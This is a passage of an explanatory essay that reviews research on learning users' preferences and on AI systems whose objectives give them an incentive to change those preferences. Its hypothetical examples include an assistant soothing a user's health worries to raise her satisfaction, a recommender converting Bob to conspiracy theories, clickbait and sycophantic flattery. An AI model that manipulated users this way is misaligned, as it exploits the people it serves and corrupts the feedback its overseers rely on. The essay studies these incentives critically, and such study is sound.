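| Data | About 208 ratings per person over as long as six years | 10,000 to 15,000 comparisons in the larger simulated sets |
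| How much of the old preference survives | Much of it | In the hardest cases, little or none |
| Effect of discounting in training | Worse predictions | Better predictions after a large change, no loss without one |

On UltraFeedback, Son and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons and discounted older ones by a factor of 0.95 per step, which is equivalent to using about 3,900 equally weighted comparisons. A film recommender that applied the same discount once a month to a viewer who rates three films a month would have the equivalent of at most 117 equally weighted ratings from which to estimate dozens of tastes. A personal assistant has similarly little data, because it learns from one user's occasional choices.

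Combining the two approaches would suit the assistant better. Its features could come from everyone's comparisons, old and new, since the program can still learn what clarity is from a clear explanation written in 2023. Only the user's own weights would depend more on recent answers, and they could change more slowly for topics she seldom mentions. Neither study tested this combination.

### Forgetting, failing to update and overapplying

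Many assistants, such as AI companions, rely on notes about the user instead of learning weights. Suppose Priya tells her assistant in March that she is vegetarian and in June that she has started eating fish. In July she asks for dinner ideas for herself and a barbecue menu for her father, who loves steak. An assistant that forgets what she said in March may offer her chicken, and one that misses the June update will leave out fish. One that applies her diet to everybody will leave steak off her father's menu.

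A test that reports one overall score can hide these differences, as three simple strategies show.

| How the assistant uses its notes | Keeps meat out of Priya's dinner | Includes fish for Priya | Includes steak for her father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | No | Yes, by luck | Yes |
| Applies her first statement everywhere | Yes | No | No |
| Applies her latest statement everywhere | Yes | Yes | No |

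The first and third strategies each pass two of the three tests, but one needs a better memory and the other needs to use its memory less often. Asking the assistant what Priya eats before asking for the menu would further distinguish the faults. If it answers correctly and then suggests chicken, the preference is in its memory but it failed to use it.

In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues gave two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, ten of a simulated user's choices in the same prompt as a new question, and the models predicted the new choice no better than chance. Forgetting can't explain this result because the earlier choices were in the prompt, so the models failed either to infer the user's preferences or to apply them. Both models are now old, and a taste for adverbs is harder to spot than a plainly stated dietary preference.

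Son and colleagues' results suggest that dates alone aren't enough for a model to keep up with changing preferences. They trained a version of the model with the time of each comparison written into the prompt. It could have learned to follow the later choices, but it mostly didn't, and it did little better than a model trained in the ordinary way.

How an assistant stores preferences can add to these errors. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that limited space in the prompt forces systems to summarise a user's history, which loses information. A note that reads only "vegetarian" omits the date and the person it applies to. "Priya eats fish but not meat, since June" takes up little more room, and Priya could check and correct it.

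### One reward model or many

Gârbacea argues that training on pooled preferences produces a model for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a pooled model will favour direct answers. With three independent 60–40 splits, only 22% of people would be in the majority on all three. Barreto and colleagues similarly point out that if 51% of users prefer one reply, a system that always gives it disappoints the other 49%.

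Gârbacea also argues that pooling disadvantages some groups, because the people who supply the comparisons are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated. She claims that personal models would help users from other backgrounds without making the service worse for anyone in the majority. She cites gains of 15 to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks.

If a personal model needs more data than a pooled one when people agree, personalisation could give users with ordinary tastes worse predictions until they have answered enough questions. A sensible system would start every user with the pooled weights and move away from them only as that user's answers accumulate.

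In reply to the objection that preferences are too unstable to train on, Gârbacea argues that some, such as a liking for a certain style, are fairly stable, while others properly depend on the situation. She also argues that instability calls for more sophisticated models. But a more sophisticated model has more parameters to estimate from the same few answers. Koren could fit a separate shift for each user and day because he could estimate from 100 million ratings how large such shifts usually are. A new assistant would need similar records from many users before it could tell one user's bad day from a change of mind.

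Collecting those records creates a privacy problem. Gârbacea warns that a system can infer someone's politics, health or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences. She recommends collecting as little as possible and letting users see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. Reward features make part of this easier, since the program could learn a user's 32 weights on her own device. But those weights may still be revealing, for example if one feature happens to track religious language. Keeping little data also makes it harder to follow changes in taste, because a system that has deleted old choices can't check whether a recent one was unusual.

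A personal model could also learn to agree with its user too much. If one of its features tracks agreement and the user's past choices give that feature a large weight, a false but flattering reply could score higher than a frank one, even if the designers also reward accuracy. A firm rule against false replies is safer than a penalty in the score, as with speeding cars.

Gârbacea proposes limits of this kind under the name "bounded personalization". The user would control style, tone and length, while accuracy and safety would stay the same for everyone, and sensitive or value-laden topics would need extra safeguards. The boundary is hard to draw in practice. A user who asks for gentle comments on her business plan is asking about tone, but a reply can be so gentle that she misses a fatal flaw it points out.

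Pooling users' ratings doesn't prevent excessive agreement either. OpenAI's GPT-4o update drew on ratings from many users and was still flattering. Gârbacea also cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She blames pooled training for suppressing differences of opinion, but a personal model that avoided taking sides could have the same effect.

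Her other worry is that a system may satisfy a user's current tastes so well that the user never discovers new ones. The system would then have trouble detecting a change in taste, because it would have the user's reactions only to the kinds of thing they already liked. The Netflix ratings may have had this weakness, since Koren reports that the company's recommendations led to 60% of its rentals. If Joe had developed a taste for musicals in 2004 and Netflix had kept offering him thrillers, his ratings might have shown only that he liked thrillers a little less.

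## Which preferences to serve when the system can change them

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget those instructions and help her order fast food. Giving her recent choices more weight would help the assistant estimate what she wants now, but not decide whether that wish should override her earlier one.

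*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) takes the example further. Suppose a company trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and the assistant learned during training that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging healthy habits. It therefore soothes her, and she goes back to eating badly and ends up truly satisfied. By then she approves of what the assistant did, but at the beginning she might have found it horrifying.

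### A separate score for each state of mind

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step choice in machine learning. In the standard model, the system takes an action at each step, the world moves to a new state, and a single reward function scores what happened. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, also lets the person change. It has five parts:

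- S, the possible states s of the world, such as what Alice has in her kitchen.
- A, the actions a open to the system, such as ordering, refusing or soothing.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she judges a step, such as how much she worries about her health.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that an action leads to a particular new state of the world and a particular new cognitive state.
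- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each cognitive state.

Each reward function can score any step, including steps that happen when the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice's reward function in January can score a burger she will eat in June, and may score it lower than her reward function in June will.

A cognitive state includes moods, beliefs and hunger as well as preferences, because current methods for learning reward functions can't reliably separate them. Alice's θ may therefore change every evening before dinner even if her preferences stay the same. The model also assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. Real designers know far less, since even a person's repeated answers about the same two kidney patients can differ through noise alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens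 their conclusion, because the difficulties they find would remain even with perfect knowledge.

Instead of adopting a new model, an engineer could treat θ as part of the state of the world and write one reward function that takes it as an input. But she would still have to decide what number to enter for a burger that Alice wants tonight and asked in January never to have. Entering the score Alice would give tonight, the obvious choice, leaves her January wish out of the calculation. Carroll and colleagues prove that an engineer can turn any rule for combining the scores into an ordinary Markov decision process, provided the state includes the full history, but she has to choose the rule first.

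In this model, a policy influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states she will pass through, compared with doing nothing. An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy that is best under that objective influences her, even if the influence is only a side effect.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist if it showed him the content and his ordinary self if it did nothing. Ordinary Bob gives inaction a score of 10 and conspiracy content −100, while converted Bob gives them −100 and 100. Bob starts out ordinary, and the table shows the totals over three steps.

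| Whose judgment counts | Do nothing each time | Show conspiracy content each time |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: Bob as he is at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Initial reward: Bob as he was at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Final reward: Bob as he is after the last step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob gives a reward of −100 at the first step and positive reward later. The total over two steps is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing, so converting him is worthwhile only if the plan has at least three steps. Under final reward, converting him is better even in a one-step plan, by 100 to 10, because the outcome is judged by the preferences the system has given him.

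Existing methods roughly match these objectives. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over time resembles real-time reward. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished replies resembles final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain sycophancy, since a model can earn a better rating by winning over the rater. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it over a long period resembles initial reward.

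A defender of real-time reward could cite the scores as evidence that Bob is better off converted, but only by assuming that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in her original state gives inaction 5 and influence 0, while in her influenced state she gives them 25 and 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. But over three steps, constant inaction totals 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours a policy she would reject in either state, because she gives both options higher scores once influenced.

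Bob also could not protect himself by reporting stronger feelings. Ordinary Bob could lower his −100 until conversion was no longer worthwhile, but converted Bob could raise his 100 in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Initial reward seems to protect Bob only because he starts out ordinary. If he started out converted, the system would keep showing him conspiracy content and would convert him again if he ever lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every month might not help, because converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy content.

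A system that maximises initial reward can also change the person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He would never start without encouragement, so an assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him. He becomes a poet and hates it. Although he now scores his life at −10 per step, the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves the ambition he started with.

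A system can influence people without persuading them of anything. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup, and each soup takes three onions and one plate. Doing a job makes the person like it more. If she starts with no liking for handling onions, on a scale from 0 to 1, handling three in a row raises it to 0.875. She gets a bonus of 1 per soup if she likes only carrying plates, but 3 if she likes only handling onions. A robot that maximises real-time reward can therefore gain by standing in front of the plates until she gives up and fetches onions. A robot that maximises initial reward would instead stop her from putting her first onion in the pot, to keep her from coming to like the job.

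### Five other objectives

The *natural shifts* reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time without the system. It is meant to let people change at their own pace instead of locking them in. Under this objective, the system leaves ordinary Bob alone, since he would never have converted by himself. But Derek would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so the system still pushes him into it. The objective also doesn't reward the system for helping someone develop better preferences than she would have developed alone.

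Under *constrained real-time* reward, the system chooses the policy with the highest real-time reward among those that let the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without its influence. This rules out all influence on preferences, including the kind people seek from a tutor or therapist. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy permitted is doing nothing.

*Myopic* reward counts only the present step, as judged by the person at that moment. Ignoring the future is meant to keep the system from trying to change anyone's future preferences. The system leaves ordinary Bob alone, because that scores 10 and the alternative scores −100, but it keeps showing conspiracy content to a converted Bob. It also favours clickbait, which gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations.

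With *privileged* reward, the system evaluates outcomes by the preferences the person would have in one cognitive state that is treated as correct, such as the state she would be in without her biases. This works well if that state is well chosen, but the objective includes no method for choosing it. The system may also lead the person away from the state it serves, as happens with Derek if it treats his ambition as his true wish.

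*ParetoUD* is the most cautious of the five. A policy qualifies only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state she could reach. The system then chooses a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy beats in one state without doing worse in another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor had taken up, but in every state would rate staying undecided as the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career, but the rule doesn't determine which.

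In Bob's case, ParetoUD permits only inaction, because ordinary Bob objects to every piece of conspiracy content. Converted Bob objects just as strongly to inaction, but his objection has no effect because the rule uses inaction as the baseline against which it compares other options. The rule therefore favours whatever would happen by default.

The next table shows what the system does under each objective with ordinary Bob, with Derek before he becomes a poet, and with a reader who is not yet disillusioned.

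| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows news, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step | Shows news |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Shows clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Shows clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
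| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Shows clickbait |
| Privileged (the starting state) | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Shows clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD do well in all three cases, but their caution has a drawback. Diana is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. Her ratings match Bob's, and the nudge changes her state just as the conspiracy content changes his. Any rule based only on the numbers must therefore treat the two cases alike, so the rules that protect Bob also prevent the trainer from nudging Diana.

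Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, though Carroll and colleagues note that nudging her could be paternalistic. They conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right behaviour. They accept that part of the problem is that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true, but doubt that anyone could collect and encode every such fact for a system that works in many different situations.

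### Why shorter planning does not remove the incentive

A designer could try to prevent influence by shortening the system's *horizon*, the number of steps over which it adds up reward. This removes some kinds of influence. If persuading someone takes 20 steps, a system trained over 10 steps can't learn to do it. If influence lowers reward at first, as with Bob under real-time reward, a short plan ends before the later gain.

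Carroll and colleagues prove that the incentive to influence the person can return as the horizon grows. Their theorem covers real-time reward in a simple setting where the person has two cognitive states, nothing happens by chance and influence cannot be reversed. If the person's average reward after influence is higher than the best average available without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

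Clickbait has the opposite pattern, because the benefit comes first. A one-step plan includes the extra click but not the reader's later disappointment, so a longer horizon can remove the incentive to use clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon may also make it worthwhile to build an addictive habit, which takes more time. In an example constructed to show how complicated this can get, influencing the user isn't worthwhile over five steps, is worthwhile over any horizon from six to 15, and stops being worthwhile at 16.

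It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, always picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and engineers keep retraining it on the resulting sessions. It gradually learns which video now will lead to more viewing later, although it never explicitly plans a sequence. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate enough predictions, this process reaches the same policy as deliberate long-term planning. Prediction errors and changing audiences would weaken the effect in practice, though Carroll and colleagues say researchers had not yet studied by how much.

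### When the person is still finding out what she likes

A person's choices sometimes change because she is discovering her tastes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan and colleagues, 2019) as a model of this. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options, such as slot machines, and can learn what each pays only by trying it. In the assistive version, the person has true preferences from the start but doesn't know them yet, and the system aims to satisfy them.

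Suppose Alice would enjoy lentil soup on 80% of evenings and fish pie on 60%, but has never eaten either. If she tries each once, she has a 12% chance of enjoying the pie but not the soup (0.6 × 0.2). If she then orders pie every night, an assistant that treats her orders as a settled preference will keep supplying it, and her later orders will not show that she would enjoy soup more often.

An assistant can learn much more from her orders if she repeats a dish whenever she enjoyed it and switches whenever she didn't. Her runs of soup will then average five dinners, and her runs of pie two and a half. If the assistant knows she chooses this way, it can infer from these runs that she likes soup better, even if it never finds out whether she enjoyed a particular dinner. Choosing for herself, she would enjoy 73% of her dinners. If the assistant ordered soup every night, she would enjoy 80%.

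To help someone like Alice, the assistant needs to model how she learns as well as how she chooses. It should treat her early orders as weak evidence, and encourage her to try a dish again before dropping it from the menu. An assistant that assumed she already knew her tastes would either accept a bad first evening as final or conclude that she changed her mind every few days.

The method depends on dinners revealing her tastes without changing them, but months of soup might give her a taste for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can aim for what a person would want if she were better informed, but argue that this doesn't help with every kind of change. When people's preferences drift, or when people deliberately cultivate new tastes or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones.

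Asking the person may not be enough to distinguish these changes from learning. Bob could describe his conversion as discovering how much he enjoys conspiracy theories. The same doubt applies to the people who wanted more AI companionship after a month with a warm chat system.

### Standards for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption, shared by all eight objectives, that the system should serve some selection of the person's preferences. Carroll co-wrote the paper, so this isn't an outside criticism. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters to someone, not the final standard. In their view, a system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, which for a general-purpose assistant means behaving as a good assistant would.

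Their good assistant admits that it isn't sure what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the values behind her requests, and these may take priority over what she asks for at the moment. It lets those values change through exploration or reflection but doesn't manipulate them, and it respects other people's interests too. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but these standards govern how it uses them.

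By these standards, Alice's assistant would probably remind her why she asked it to refuse, check whether she had changed her mind, and then let her decide. It would not soothe her worries just to make her easier to please. Roles can also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the scores alone could not, because a personal trainer's job includes nudging tired people to exercise, but a recommender's job doesn't include converting people to conspiracy theories.

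Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim that companies already train language models partly in this way. Raters who judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful are applying a standard, and they may not choose the reply they would enjoy most.

A system with separate standards for separate tasks could still have an incentive to influence its user. Suppose an assistant can score 5 points for ordering fast food well and 2 for coaching Alice to eat better. If it maximises its total across tasks, it gains by persuading her to give up the coaching. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building the system so that it ranks two outcomes only if the user gave the same sequence of instructions in both. It would then try to do each task well but have no preference about which task Alice gave it. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this at scale. The design also wouldn't prevent accidental influence,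 which Carroll's definition includes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on the standards for which changes are acceptable. They don't think counting every opinion equally is enough, because if most of the people who rate a model's replies are insensitive to insults aimed at a minority, the model will learn to produce such insults. They therefore suggest sometimes giving more weight to the people a harm affects most directly.

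This answer gives the decision to more people than the user and the company, but they would have the difficult task of agreeing on what counts as manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones. Some of the negotiators may also be users whose views the system has already shaped. Until the negotiators agree, the company that builds the assistant will in practice set the standard.

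### Limits on how preferences change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat influence as natural and unavoidable, so they see the task as governing it. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, because inaction always qualifies. Inaction always passes the first step, which requires an option to be no worse than inaction, but the second step can rule it out, as it does in Taylor's case, where encouraging either career is better in every state. The objection holds for people like Bob, whose preferences in different states conflict completely, and Carroll and colleagues make the same criticism of their own rule.

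Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should maximise its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only through policies that satisfy five constraints:

1. *Inner coherence*: the system must not cause too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
2. *Reflective endorsement*: at the end of the period, she must not strongly regret how things went.
3. *Bounded influence*: her preferences must stay within set limits of where they would have been under a comparison policy, such as teaching by a human tutor.
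4. *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences must not be expected to grow.
5. *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement alone would not protect Bob, because he has no regrets once he is converted. Epistemic integrity should protect him if the conspiracy theories are false and reliable evidence is available. But many preference changes don't involve factual errors. Kanwal and Tran worry about a recommender that shortens people's attention spans by showing them ever faster videos. A viewer could end up liking those videos without believing anything false, so protecting her would depend largely on the limits on influence.

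The formula for those limits, which they present as part of a sketch, doesn't quite do what they intend. Suppose a viewer's liking for long films would have stayed at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a recommender lowers it to 0.75 in the first week and it stays there. The formula adds the gap of 0.05 every week, so the total reaches 1 after 20 weeks, although her taste changed only in the first. The formula for limiting the speed of change also applies to the whole gap rather than the latest change, so it would allow a jump to the maximum gap in one step.

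The formula also compares only averages. If a recommender were equally likely to push a moderate viewer left or right by the same amount, her expected position wouldn't change, and the measured influence would be zero. Carroll's definition would count this as influence, because it compares the probabilities of all the states she might reach.

Kanwal and Tran divide the decision about acceptable changes among several parties. Designers and institutions control how the system presents information and asks questions, while the person's preferences at the end of the period determine whether she endorses the result. Kanwal and Tran do not specify who should set the limits, choose the comparison policy or decide which changes count as improvements, though they say their framework is meant to make such choices explicit. They also accept that comparing a system against no intervention is inadequate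 when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since intervention may then be necessary to preserve her agency, but someone would have to decide when that exception applies.

Neither proposal provides a formula for avoiding the choice Carroll and colleagues describe, between accepting a system that does too little and judging which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count. They also suggest letting people express preferences about how their own preferences change, though their model can't represent such preferences directly.

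Alice could do this on the first day. She might ask the assistant to remind her of her reasons if she changes her mind, and to wait a day before ordering fast food. This would give her some control over how she changes, without binding her permanently. Bob could do the same only if someone told him beforehand that the system might change what he wants.
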